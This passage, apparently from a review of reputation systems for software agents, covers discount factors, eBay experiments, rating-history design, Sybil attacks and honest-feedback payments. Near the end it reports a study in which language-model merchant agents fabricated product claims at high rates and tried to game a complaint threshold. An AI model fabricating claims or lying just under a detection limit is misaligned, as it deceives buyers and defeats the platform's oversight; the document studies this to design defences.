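A seller that cuts its price by a third each round, first from 60 to 40, has a discount factor of 0.75, compared with about 0.99 for a seller that cuts its price by a tenth each round.

A seller can likewise estimate a buyer's discount factor from how eager it is to close the deal. Suppose the seller knows that an item is worth 100 to the buyer. The buyer turns down a price of 60 and accepts 50 in the next round, although it expects the price to fall to 42 in the round after. It preferred a gain of 50 one round later to an immediate gain of 40, so its discount factor is above 40/50, or 0.80. It also preferred a gain of 50 now to one of 58 a round later, so its discount factor is at most 50/58, or about 0.86.

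This estimate depends on knowing what the item is worth to the buyer. If it is worth 80 instead of 100, the same behaviour implies a discount factor between 0.67 and 0.79. A seller that doesn't know the item's value to the buyer learns only which combinations of value and discount factor fit the buyer's behaviour.

A buyer's choice of product is often weaker evidence of its discount factor. Hazard and Singh consider a buyer that gets 30 per round from a working item. It can pay 1 for an item that lasts 4 rounds on average, 10 for one that lasts 50, or 20 for one that lasts 200. If it picks the item priced at 10, its discount factor could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.80.

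Competition also makes these signals harder to interpret. If many buyers want the same item, even a patient buyer has to buy quickly before somebody else does. If there are too many sellers, a patient seller may cut its price quickly to avoid being left with unsold goods.

### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that agents are rational is hard to reconcile with a seller's mixed record. Seller B made 48 good deliveries and 12 bad ones. If the stakes were the same each time, every good delivery implies that B's discount factor is at or above some threshold, and every bad one implies that it is at or below that threshold. Only the threshold itself fits both, which would be a coincidence, and it is much more likely that some parcels broke by accident. Hazard and Singh acknowledge that a buyer has to allow for error when signals are noisy, but their examples leave noise out.

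If a seller always supplies good work because its program gives it no other option, buyers will gradually conclude that it is very patient. Their predictions of its behavior will be correct until someone changes the program. Hazard and Singh suggest combining discount factors with measures of skill. A buyer could use something like the beta estimate to predict how often the seller will fail by accident, and the discount factor to predict whether it will cheat for immediate gain.

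Comparing utilities requires information that buyers rarely have. In the $5 example, the buyer has to know the seller's costs and how many customers the seller expects to lose. If a poor item costs $3 to make instead of $1, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and a good delivery is weaker evidence of patience. When the seller is another firm's software, the buyer may have to guess these figures, and errors in the guesses can make the reputation estimate wrong.

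The assumption that an agent's patience is stable is most likely to fail when the buyer most needs a warning. Hazard and Singh mention that a business close to bankruptcy may stop checking the quality of its goods, and that a change of owner or a decision to leave the market can also change an agent's discount factor. For example, the new owner of an ERC-8004 handle may be much less patient than the old one.

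Hazard and Singh also concede that patience does not make an agent honest when nobody is watching. A thief who expects never to be caught can have a very high discount factor. Patience gives an agent a reason to protect its reputation, so the measure is informative only where cheating would damage that reputation.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

Applying the honesty condition requires an estimate of how much a good reputation earns. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing prices on eBay. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) lists 15 earlier studies with very different results. Livingston found that golf-club sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned about $46 more per sale than newcomers, over 10% of the average price. Three others found no benefit from positive ratings. Such comparisons are difficult because experienced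 sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and have better goods.

Resnick and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author of the study, had a net score of more than 2,000 on eBay and a single negative rating. He paired similar lots of old postcards and used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new names with no ratings. He provided the same service under every name and listed the two lots in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the match.

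Across 198 pairs of lots, Swanson sold 63% of those listed under his established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established name. This estimate is not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 19%.

Some of the premium may also have come from buyers' direct experience with Swanson instead of his public ratings. Past customers who had left him ratings accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots under his own name and 11% under the new names. Resnick and colleagues could not rule out that these customers caused the whole premium.

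Still, the experiment compares a good name with a new one, which is the right comparison for a market in which sellers can change their names. At the median price of $14.99, the premium was $1.23 per lot. A seller that kept a buyer's money and sent nothing would gain at most about $15, which an honest seller could earn in premiums on about 12 lots. Swanson listed dozens of lots a week, so if one fraud ruined his good name, he would clearly lose more than he gained.

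It is less clear whether one fraud would have cost him that much. In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers and gave each seller one or two negative ratings. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs under new names with and without negative ratings. He sold 16 lots under the clean names and 14 under the others, with no significant difference in what buyers would pay. Only a large effect would have shown up in such a small sample. Resnick and colleagues think that most buyers looked only at the net score, which eBay displayed next to each lot, and did not click through to the complaints.

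Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect on sales. A seller's weekly sales grew by an average of 5% before its first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. If those rates lasted ten weeks, sales of 100 a week would rise to 163 in the first case and fall to 43 in the second. A study of prices alone would miss most of this loss.

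Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect. This fits the honesty condition, since a seller that has already lost its good reputation has less reason to be careful. But Cabral and Hortacsu observed sellers instead of assigning ratings at random, so other explanations are possible. A seller that becomes careless or runs short of good stock might lose sales and receive complaints at the same time, even if no buyer reads the ratings.

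They also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. Some may have decided to leave and then cheated because they no longer needed a good reputation. Others may have done badly and given up.

The two studies may disagree partly because eBay changed its website. Resnick and colleagues ran their experiment before 2003, when eBay began to show buyers the percentage of positive ratings. They cite an early version of Cabral and Hortacsu's work, in which the share of negative ratings affected prices only after this change. The value of a good reputation therefore seems to depend heavily on what buyers can see at a glance. Giardini and colleagues cite Diekmann and colleagues (2014), who found that negative ratings lower prices more than positive ones raise them. All these figures come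 from markets with human buyers, and a program that reads every rating might react much more strongly to a single complaint.

### How a learning agent values its own good name

An agent that learns by trial and error can estimate the value of its good name without solving any equations. In reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate of the total discounted reward it can expect from each situation, and adjusts that estimate after every round. Suppose an agent earns 2 per round in good standing and nothing in bad standing. After an honest round in good standing, it updates its estimate V to

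V + α(2 + δV − V),

where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one round changes the estimate. The programmer usually chooses both α and δ, so a buyer with access to the code could look up the discount factor instead of inferring it.

With a discount factor of 0.9, V settles at 20, while the estimate for bad standing stays at 0. The gap is the learned value of good standing. An agent that has learned these values will stay honest, because honesty earns 2 now and future rewards worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, for a total of 20. Cheating would earn 12 now, the usual 2 plus an extra 10, and nothing afterwards.

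An agent that starts with both estimates at 0 values honesty at 2 and cheating at 12, so it cheats at the first opportunity. If bad standing is permanent, it never learns what good standing was worth. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need 81 honest rounds to raise its estimate enough to make honesty the better choice. A programmer can avoid this by giving good standing a high initial value, so that the agent stays honest while it learns.

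The learned value also depends on the other agents. If they are still learning too and do not yet avoid agents in bad standing, an agent earns the same whether its standing is good or bad. Its estimates for the two cases then converge, and it correctly learns that good standing has no value to it.

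## Does a good record predict good behaviour once agents know they are rated?

An agent that can estimate the value of its reputation will consider that value whenever it decides how to behave, so its record partly reflects those calculations. Seller A's 9 good deliveries out of 10 may mean that A packs carefully, or that A never had an order worth cheating on.

### Signalling and sanctioning

Like Witkowski, Dellarocas (2003) distinguishes two roles of ratings in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*. Signalling, which Dellarocas calls "learning", shows who is honest or able, while sanctioning, or "discipline", deters opportunists from cheating.

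Most markets are mixed, and Hazard and Singh propose a way to measure the mixture. In their example, a buyer can get a laptop from one seller for $400 or from another for $350. Both sellers claim to have refurbished their laptops. If they have, the laptops are worth $500 and $490 to the buyer, and if they haven't, $200 and $250. The choice of seller changes the buyer's gain by at most $100, but whether the seller did the work changes it by $270 on average. After similar calculations for the two sellers, Hazard and Singh average the results over all three agents and find that choosing a partner accounts for 44% of the combined difference and conduct for 56%. A rating system for this market should therefore put slightly more emphasis on sanctioning.

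The mixture matters because ratings predict very little if all sellers are alike. Suppose parcels arrive safely 90% of the time after careful packing and 60% of the time after careless packing. An opportunist that packs carefully half the time, whatever its rating, delivers safely 75% of the time. If buyers know they face such a seller, one safe delivery doesn't change their forecast for the next. If they think there is a 10% chance that the seller is always careful, they initially put the probability of a safe delivery at 76.5%, and one safe delivery raises it to only 76.8%.

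Witkowski shows that even such a small doubt can help a site encourage honest ratings. The site can pay each buyer according to how its report compares with another buyer's, but this works only if one buyer's experience is informative about the other's. Witkowski proves that such payments cannot guarantee honest reports when the seller is certainly an opportunist, but can once buyers believe that the seller might be committed to cooperating.

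### How long a record should be

Ratings can give a seller a reason to behave well even when they reveal nothing about its abilities. Dellarocas analyses a site that shows buyers only how many of a seller's last N ratings were negative. Surprisingly, N makes no difference to the best outcome the site can achieve, so showing only the latest rating works as well as showing the whole history.

The case of N = 1 shows how this is possible. Suppose careful packing costs the seller 1, buyers value a safe parcel at 20 and a broken one at nothing, and the seller's discount factor is 0.9. Buyers who expect careful packing pay 18. If the seller's latest rating is negative, they pay 3.7 less. Carelessness then saves the seller 1 now but makes a negative rating 30 percentage points more likely, which costs it

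0.9 × 0.3 × 3.7 = 1.

The seller therefore gains nothing by being careless. It also makes sense for buyers to pay the lower price if they expect a seller with a negative rating to pack carefully only about 38% of the time. The seller may well pack carefully that often, because it is indifferent between careful and careless packing. A seller that starts with a positive rating earns an average of about 16.7 per round, compared with 17 if it could commit to careful packing. Dellarocas proves that publishing a longer history would not close this gap.

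One rating is almost useless for signalling a seller's quality, because an excellent seller and a mediocre one can easily get the same score. A site designer therefore has to decide how much signalling matters relative to the site's other problems before choosing how much history to show.

Human behaviour fits the theory only roughly. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) describes a laboratory game run by Keser in which strangers had to trust one another. Ratings increased trust, and the game went slightly better when players saw all of a partner's ratings than when they saw only the latest one. One explanation is that people differ in honesty, so a longer record helped players decide whom to trust.

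Market data is harder to interpret. In one set of eBay data, 99.1% of buyers' comments on sellers were positive. Dellarocas points out that this may be because the threat of bad ratings kept sellers honest, or because unhappy buyers feared retaliation. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied what happened when a market reduced the strategic bias in its buyers' ratings. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but the number of sellers leaving did not rise, as it should have if ratings worked mainly by exposing bad sellers. It seems many sellers could have done better all along but made the effort only when ratings became more accurate.

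### Spending a good name

An agent that behaves well only to protect its score can do good work until the score is high enough, then cut quality while still charging the prices that its reputation allows. When the score has fallen far enough, it goes back to doing good work.

*Reputation Dynamics and Convergence* (Hazard and Singh, 2009) gives the example of file-sharing networks where members have to upload files before they can download any. Members earn reputation by uploading and spend it by downloading, much like a currency, so a high score means only that a member has not yet spent what it earned.

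Whether an agent with a good score starts doing bad work depends on how much one more good job would add to its later income. Suppose clients pay an agent 20 times its score in each round, where the score is roughly the share of its past jobs that were good. A good job costs the agent 10, and its discount factor is 0.8. After ten jobs, doing the next one well instead of badly raises the score by 1/12 at first and by less as more jobs follow. The extra income is worth only about 6.6 today, less than the cost of 10, so the agent does a bad job. Because payment is proportional to the score, the extra income is the same whether the agent's score is 0.9 or 0.2, so a high score gives it no extra reason to do good work.

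A long record weakens an agent's incentive to do good work. After 100 jobs, one more good job is worth only about 0.9 to the agent, because it barely changes the score. A job that costs 5 to do well would be worth the effort after ten jobs but not after 100. The economist Bengt Holmström found the same pattern in a model of careers, where employees work hardest when they are new because employers have not yet formed a firm opinion of them. Dellarocas therefore recommends publishing only recent ratings. A forgetting factor of 0.9 should have a similar effect, since the latest job always makes up about a tenth of the record.

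Sometimes the incentive to behave well is weakest at the start. Dellarocas describes a model by Diamond in which some borrowers always choose safe projects, some always choose risky ones, and a third group chooses whatever pays best. If lenders expect many risky borrowers, they charge newcomers such high interest that the third group chooses risky projects too. Those in the group who happen to avoid default come to look safe, so lenders charge them less, and safe projects only then become their most profitable choice. Their clean records came from luck, but the records correctly predict careful behaviour because these borrowers would now lose their low interest rates if they defaulted.

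A bad rating can be self-fulfilling in a similar way, since a seller with less reputation to protect makes less effort. The model that Cabral and Hortacsu tested on eBay data also suggests that good sellers may first collect positive ratings by buying goods. A record built this way shows that an agent pays for what it buys, but it is little evidence of how well the agent will ship what it sells.

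### The Macau tests

*Macau* (Hazard and Singh, 2013) tested how several reputation systems perform against an agent that plans its behaviour to profit from its score. In each round, this agent, the target, decides whether to do a rater a favour, which lowers the target's payoff by 1 to 12 and raises the rater's by 10 to 30. The rater then decides whether to return the favour, and the target's expected payoff depends on its updated score.

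The targets are identical except for their discount factors, which range from 0 to 0.8. The rater is perfectly patient, meaning it does not care when it receives a gain. An impatient rater would complicate the test, since a target might refuse a favour only because it did not expect one in return.

Hazard and Singh judge each system by four criteria, whose initials give the study its name.

- **Monotonicity.** Targets that are worth more to the patient rater should end up with better reputations. A system that leaves all targets with the same reputation is "nondiscriminatory".
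- **Accuracy.** If a target's score is wrong, the next interaction should bring it close to the value at which it will eventually settle. The error is the average remaining gap, as a fraction of the full range of scores.
- **Convergence.** Near that final value, small errors should disappear quickly. Hazard and Singh measure what fraction of a small error is left after each interaction. If the fraction is 0.9, about 35% of the error remains after ten interactions, and if it is 0.1, practically nothing does.
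- **Unambiguity.** A target should end up with the same score whatever the rater believed at the start. A manager who gives more opportunities to new employees he expects to excel violates this criterion, because his first impressions can become self-fulfilling.

To find a target's best strategy, a program starts from a given score and tries every sequence of favours and refusals. It adds up the discounted costs and payments of each sequence and picks the most profitable one. If r is the current score, the value of that score to the target is

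U(r) = max over σ of [u(r, σ) + δU(N(r, σ))],

where σ is the choice between a favour and a refusal, u is the immediate payoff, N is the resulting score and δ is the discount factor. The sequences are long enough to capture 95% of the value of an endless series. With a discount factor of 0.8, this takes 14 decisions, or 16,384 sequences. With 0.9, it would take 29 decisions and more than 500 million sequences, which is why very patient agents are hard to test.

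The program repeats this for scores across the whole range, which shows where each target's score will settle.

| System | Same final score from any start? | Do better targets end up with better reputations? | Fraction of a small error left | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta, payment rises with the square root of the score | Yes | Yes | 0 or 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta, payment proportional to the score or its square | Yes | No, all end up alike | 0.9 | 0.45 |
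| Certainty | No | No result | 1 | No result |
| TRAVOS | Yes | Yes, but most end up alike | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probabilistic reciprocity | No | Yes | Never settles | 0.2 |
| Discount factor | Yes | Yes | Under 0.1 | 0.02 |

When payment was proportional to the beta score, no target did any favours. Each one used up whatever reputation it started with, and all the scores fell towards the minimum. This is to be expected if a favour costs more than it adds to later income. A favour that cost little enough would still be worth doing, so the result probably depends on which costs and benefits Hazard and Singh combined.

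The beta model did better when payment rose with the square root of the score. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds more than twice as much income as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, so targets have more reason to raise a low score than to improve a high one. The best strategy for targets was to build a reputation and then exploit it. More patient targets had higher scores in the end, so the score was at least somewhat informative.

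Wang and Singh's Certainty model, which gives less weight to scores based on little evidence, gave rated agents no reason to improve until their score passed a threshold. Above it, they always behaved well, so their behaviour depended on their starting score. In Sen's probabilistic reciprocity, an agent keeps a running balance of the favours it has exchanged with each partner. The balance often changed sharply after an interaction and never settled.

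The discount-factor measure was by far the most accurate, with an error of about 0.02, a tenth of TRAVOS's. A target could not maintain a false reputation for long, because its choices showed how much it valued later gains. The comparison may overrate TRAVOS. Hazard and Singh write in the 2009 version that TRAVOS's good results on the other criteria matter little, since scores that all converge to the same point do not help a rater choose.

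### Limits of the tests

The tests favour the winning measure because the targets differed only in patience, which is what the discount factor measures. Hazard and Singh had proposed that measure themselves, as had Smith and desJardins. Hazard and Singh concede that its success is not surprising, because its designers had moral hazard in mind more than the other systems' designers did.

The systems also used different rules for returning favours. Under the discount-factor measure, a rater returned the full favour if it thought the target was patient enough, and nothing otherwise. Under the beta model, the favour returned grew gradually with the score. Losing everything below a cut-off is a much stronger threat than losing a few percent, so some of the difference in results may come from these rules. Hazard and Singh could have checked this by testing the beta score with the same kind of cut-off.

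The ranking could easily reverse for targets that differ in skill, because a rater that treats every failure as a choice would mistake accidents for impatience. Hazard and Singh accept that a system may work well for adverse selection and badly for moral hazard. Their results are strong evidence that the beta score is a poor defence against an agent that plans around it, but they do not show how many real agents plan this way.

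### When the agent changes but its name does not

A software agent can change suddenly while keeping the same name, because its owner may install a new model, rewrite its instructions or sell it. Hazard and Singh kept each target's type fixed throughout their tests. They argue that a system with good accuracy and convergence would quickly update its estimate of a target that changed. This seems right as long as the system can distinguish the old type from the new one.

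The beta estimate responds slowly when an agent's behaviour changes. Suppose an agent did 90 of its first 100 jobs well and then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 60% of the time. A client that requires a score of at least 0.7 would typically keep hiring it for almost 200 more jobs. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score would fall below 0.7 after about eight jobs. But the client would also lose most of its evidence about agents whose behaviour stayed the same after a model update.

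A client that knows about the update can do better by giving the old version's record less weight, since it is only partly relevant to the new version. With a weight of 0.1, the 100 old jobs count as 9 good and 1 bad, and the score falls below 0.7 after about 16 more jobs. The client could learn the right weight by checking how well other agents' records before an update predicted their results afterwards. The weight might be high after a small change to the instructions and low after a change of model.

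The two views of reputation also differ on what a record should be attached to. On the signalling view, it should be attached to whatever determines the agent's abilities, such as its model, instructions and tools. Agents with the same setup could then share a record, which would provide far more evidence than any one agent could. On the sanctioning view, the record should be attached to the party that decides how the agent behaves and loses money when clients leave, usually the owner.

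Using one record both to predict results and to give owners a reason to choose good versions creates problems. If 100 owners share the record of a common model, a careless owner bears only about 1% of the damage it does to the shared score. If the record belongs to the owner and survives every update, the owner can switch to a cheaper model and charge the old price until clients notice. A marketplace could instead keep a record for each version, for prediction, and a separate one for each owner, as an incentive.

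A good record is harder to interpret when agents can sell their names. Dellarocas describes work by Tadelis in which a market for names gives old agents as much reason to make an effort as young ones, because an agent that is about to leave can still sell its name. But Tadelis, like Mailath and Samuelson, found that incompetent agents are likely to buy good names and use up the reputations attached to them. It therefore helps a client to know when a name was last sold and how its current owner has performed since.

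### What would settle the matter

Researchers have mostly tested each kind of system on agents that suit it. Hazard and Singh note that designers of signalling systems typically test them against invented malicious behaviours, such as misbehaving at random. Designers of systems for strategic agents usually don't try to measure the agents' attributes. A beta estimate works well for an agent with a fixed success rate, and estimating a discount factor works well for an agent that maximizes discounted income.

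A fairer test needs agents that were not written to fit either definition, such as people. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* describes a web-based experiment that simulated an online market. Earlier research had found that when contracts force people to cooperate, they are less trustworthy after enforcement ends than if it had never existed. Reputation systems could instead reinforce trustworthiness. People's good conduct under ratings may therefore be more than a calculated response to them, but this may not be true of software.

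Agents built on language models would be a more direct test, because no programmer has to specify when they should cheat. Researchers could give these agents a series of small jobs, telling half that future clients will see their ratings and the other half that nobody will. If both groups behave alike, their records reflect ability or habit more than incentives. Each agent would then get one much larger job, with enough at stake to make cheating tempting. The researchers would make two separate predictions of its behaviour, one from its success rate and one from the patience implied by its earlier choices.

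Researchers could then replace the model behind some of the names and repeat the large job. If success rates predicted behaviour better than patience did, clients could rely mainly on past results, provided they knew when a model had changed. If patience was the better predictor, clients would also need to know what the agent stood to gain by cheating, and many small successes would be poor evidence about a large order.

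## Can an estimate survive agents that try to distort it?

An agent can improve its reputation by tampering with the evidence instead of doing better work. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) describes three threats: agents that start again under a new name, dishonest or careless feedback, and fake identities. New names mainly undermine reputation defined by an agent's record, false feedback undermines reputation defined by third-party reports, and fake identities undermine reputation defined by a group's regard. A buyer's own experience with a seller is the hardest evidence to distort, but the buyer may not recognize a seller who returns under a new name.

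### New names and what they cost newcomers

The beta estimate for an unknown seller is 0.5, so a seller that scores 0.25 after 2 good deliveries out of 10 can double its score by registering under a new name. Beliefs about types have the same weakness. One act of cheating can reduce the probability that a seller is the committed type to zero, but a new name restores it to the prior. The honesty condition also changes, because a seller that cheats and then changes its name loses only the difference between what an established name and a new one would earn, rather than all its future business.

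Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem in a large community whose members meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so everybody cooperates. But when players can freely change their names, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. The remedy is to make newcomers cooperate with established players, even though those players sometimes cheat them.

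With α = 0.1, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, for the following reasons.

1. Cheating a cooperative partner gains a player 1.
2. If it then changes its name, it has a 90% chance of meeting an established player in the next round. Being cheated costs it 2, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.585 × 2 = 1.05. It also gives up the chance to collect dues from a newcomer, worth about 0.06.
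3. It has a 10% chance of leaving before that round, so the total expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11, or 1. Cheating therefore gains it nothing.

Dues are wasteful because the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains only 1. The average payoff per round is

1 − α / (2 − α),

or about 0.95 instead of 1. If a fifth of the players leave each round, it falls to 0.89.

Demanding dues from all newcomers is unfair to honest ones, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes. Players could instead demand dues only after a round in which somebody cheated. But if 1,000 players each cheat by accident 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 has no cheating, so they would still demand dues after almost every round. Starting newcomers on low-stakes deals is even less efficient, because nobody receives what the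 newcomers lose.

Real communities impose dues on newcomers in various ways. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and game-card traders who make newcomers send their cards first. In Shapiro's model of quality, a new seller's dues are the losses it takes on its work until buyers trust the quality.

An entry fee can replace dues, and no value is lost if the community shares out the money. In the example, the fee has to cost a cheat at least 1.11. But players value money differently. If a rich player cares about money only a hundredth as much as a poor one, the fee must be 111 to deter the rich player. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 during its stay, so it won't join.

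Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks that a person has not already received one, then signs a new name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person remains anonymous but cannot get a second identifier, so newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. For software agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, because an owner can copy a program any number of times. Somebody would then have to verify the owners, which many open systems were designed to avoid.

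### Many names at once

In a Sybil attack, an agent controls several identities at once and makes them praise one another. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that no "symmetric" reputation function can prevent this. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if renaming the agents leaves their reputations unchanged. Symmetry seems fair because it means that only the ratings count.

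In the proof, an attacker copies the network. Suppose X, Y and Z have rated one another, as in the EigenTrust example, but no agent is pre-trusted and Z has the lowest score. Z creates three fakes, X′, Y′ and Z′, which give one another the same ratings that X, Y and Z gave. The copy differs from the original only in its agents' names. Scores from a symmetric function don't depend on names, so X′ gets the same score as X, and Z now controls an agent tied for first place. The same method works against any symmetric function that ranks some agents above others. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, adds that no symmetric function is safe even if attackers can create only one extra identity.

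The solution is to treat some agents differently from the start, for example by measuring trust outward from the buyer or from agents it already knows. EigenTrust does this with its pre-trusted agents, but that is not enough. With a = 0.2, suppose an attacker receives a score of x from honest agents, then creates one fake agent, and the two give all their ratings to each other. In each round, 80% of the attacker's score goes to the fake and 80% of the fake's score comes back, so the attacker's score rises to about x/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.8x.

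A method based on maximum flow prevents this kind of inflation. It treats each rating as a pipe of limited width and scores an agent by how much could flow to it from the buyer. If honest agents' ratings let at most 5 units reach an attacker, no fake identity connected to the buyer only through that attacker can score more than 5, however highly the fakes rate one another.

The attacker can still improve its rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose the buyer rates V at 3 and W at 2, and V rates W at 2. V scores 3, while W scores 4, because 2 units reach it directly and 2 through V. V then splits into two unlinked identities, one that receives the buyer's rating and one that rates W. W's score drops to 2, and V's first identity overtakes it with 3. This example supports Loiseau, who says that maximum flow protects scores but not ranks, over Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), who say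 in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that it protects both.

PathRank, which scores each agent by the best single path of ratings leading to it, protects both scores and ranks. An agent V cannot lower the score of an agent ranked above it, because the best path to that agent doesn't go through V. However, PathRank ignores all other paths, so a seller with a hundred good recommendations may rank no higher than a seller with one.

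Even if no fake outranks its creator, a group of fakes may still gain unearned reputation. If an attacker does enough honest work to earn a maximum-flow score of 5 and places ten fakes behind itself, each fake can also score 5, for a total of 50. Stannat and colleagues therefore measure the ratio of the fakes' total reputation to what the attacker earned through real work. Under maximum flow, this ratio has no upper limit.

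Fake agents can also act as witnesses. TRAVOS gives little weight to a witness with no history, but the reports of a hundred such witnesses add up. If each reported 20 good deliveries out of 20, the estimate for a seller with one good delivery out of four would rise from 0.33 to about 0.72.

*Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) proves that untrusted parties can exploit any reputation score on which everybody has to agree. Personalised scores can avoid this, since a buyer can ignore agents it has no reason to trust, but they are closer to the buyer's own opinion. The result is a serious problem for defining reputation as a group's regard, which seems to require one score per agent.

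### False reports and polite ones

Real customers may still give misleading ratings. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder urged users to post negative feedback when a trading partner deserved it, apparently because users were holding back for fear of getting a negative rating in return. One buyer received a refund larger than the price he had paid, along with a request not to leave a negative comment. Giardini and colleagues note that many people leave no feedback at all, and that those who do tend to be positive.

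Buyers who leave no rating can change how sellers rank. Suppose satisfied buyers leave a rating half the time and dissatisfied ones a tenth of the time. Seller B, with 48 good and 12 bad deliveries, then gets about 24 good ratings and 1 bad one, which raises its beta estimate from 0.79 to 0.92. Seller A, with 9 good deliveries and 1 bad one, gets between 4 and 5 good ratings and probably no bad ones, so its estimate stays at about 0.83. B overtakes A because more of its bad deliveries go unrated.

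A site can prevent retaliation within a deal by hiding both ratings until both sides have submitted theirs. This does not help if the buyer fears losing the seller's goodwill or doesn't want to be unkind.

The site can also pay buyers to report honestly. In Loiseau's example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality, and a buyer has a good experience with a high-quality product 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time. Simply paying buyers to agree with one another would fail, because a buyer who has a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54. The buyer would therefore expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

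"Peer prediction" instead treats each report as a forecast of another buyer's report. Reporting a good experience counts as forecasting a 71% chance that the other buyer will report one too, and reporting a bad experience counts as forecasting a 54% chance. The site pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report, plus a constant to keep payments positive. If others are honest, a buyer maximises its expected payment by reporting truthfully, because the truthful report gives the accurate forecast. After a bad experience, its expected score before the constant is added is −0.69 if it is honest and −0.76 if it lies.

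Loiseau notes that it is also an equilibrium for buyers to all report good experiences or all report bad ones, but considers both less likely than honesty. In this example, however, a buyer scores −0.34 if everyone always reports a good experience, compared with an average of −0.63 if everyone is honest. Buyers therefore have a reason to agree to report only good experiences, and software agents could do so easily. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings look for payments that keep honesty worthwhile when raters collude.

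Filtering is a simpler defence, in which the buyer discards reports far from the average. Suppose honest witnesses report a success rate of 0.8, liars report 0.1, and the buyer discards any report more than 0.3 from the average.

| Honest witnesses | Liars | Average of all reports | What the filter discards | Estimate after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | 0.59 | The lies | 0.80 |
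| 5 | 5 | 0.45 | Everything | None |
| 4 | 6 | 0.38 | The honest reports | 0.10 |

When most witnesses lie, filtering makes the estimate worse than the plain average, and an attacker who can easily create new identities can create that majority. A minority of liars can still distort the estimate somewhat by exaggerating less. If the three liars in the first row reported 0.45 instead, their reports would pass the filter and lower the estimate to about 0.70. The filter also removes honest witnesses whose experience is unusual, such as the one customer on a slow network.

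### Sellers whose claims nobody can check

Sometimes even an honest buyer cannot tell whether it got what the seller promised, for instance when a label says "organic". *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated marketplace that uses real catalogues from 3,350 brands. Language-model agents acted as merchants and wrote their own product listings. The researchers hid some of each product's true features from the merchant and counted a claim as fabricated if the full record did not support it.

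Telling the four models acting as merchants, all from 2024 or 2025, to be honest did little, and they still fabricated at rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure. Models acting as buyers chose a listing with a single invented feature over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

The platform sees only complaints, and some of these come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. The proposed penalty subtracts

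c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

from a merchant's reputation r, where D is its complaint rate and c sets the overall severity. The platform forgives complaints up to τ, about 7.5% here, because mistaken complaints run at about 5%. The factor 1 + λr punishes highly rated merchants more, since buyers question their claims less and so complain less often. With λ = 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with a reputation near zero.

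Honest merchants kept all their sales under the new rule. They kept 96% under the beta reputation system and 91% under a flat penalty, because both punish mistaken complaints. The new rule also produced the best results for buyers with all four models.

But the penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. They fabricated much less only when they also received a note after each drop in their score suggesting that they reconsider what might have caused it. When they kept this lesson in memory, the share of fabricated claims fell by 0.57 and 0.62 for the two models that lied most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two.

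The note's wording may account for much of the change in the merchants' behavior, which weakens the evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the merchants were honest out of self-interest. A generic note had almost no effect, with or without a penalty, but a version of the effective note that appeared in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. In a real market, the platform does not control a merchant's instructions, so the merchant's owner would have to install the note. A platform can still reduce a liar's sales, which protects buyers whether or not the liar learns anything.

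Forgiving some complaints lets merchants get away with small lies. A perfectly calculating merchant could lie as much as possible while staying below τ. This would mislead 2.3% of buyers in the basic setting and 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When researchers told models to exploit this loophole, the models lied far too much and lost their reputations. A more capable model might come closer to the limit.

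The platform also has to estimate how common mistaken complaints are. It uses the merchants with the fewest complaints, which works if nearly honest merchants are the largest group. They may not be in a market where most claims are fabricated. Yang and colleagues did not test colluding merchants, which could file false complaints against an honest competitor and push it above the limit.

### Reputation in debates among agents

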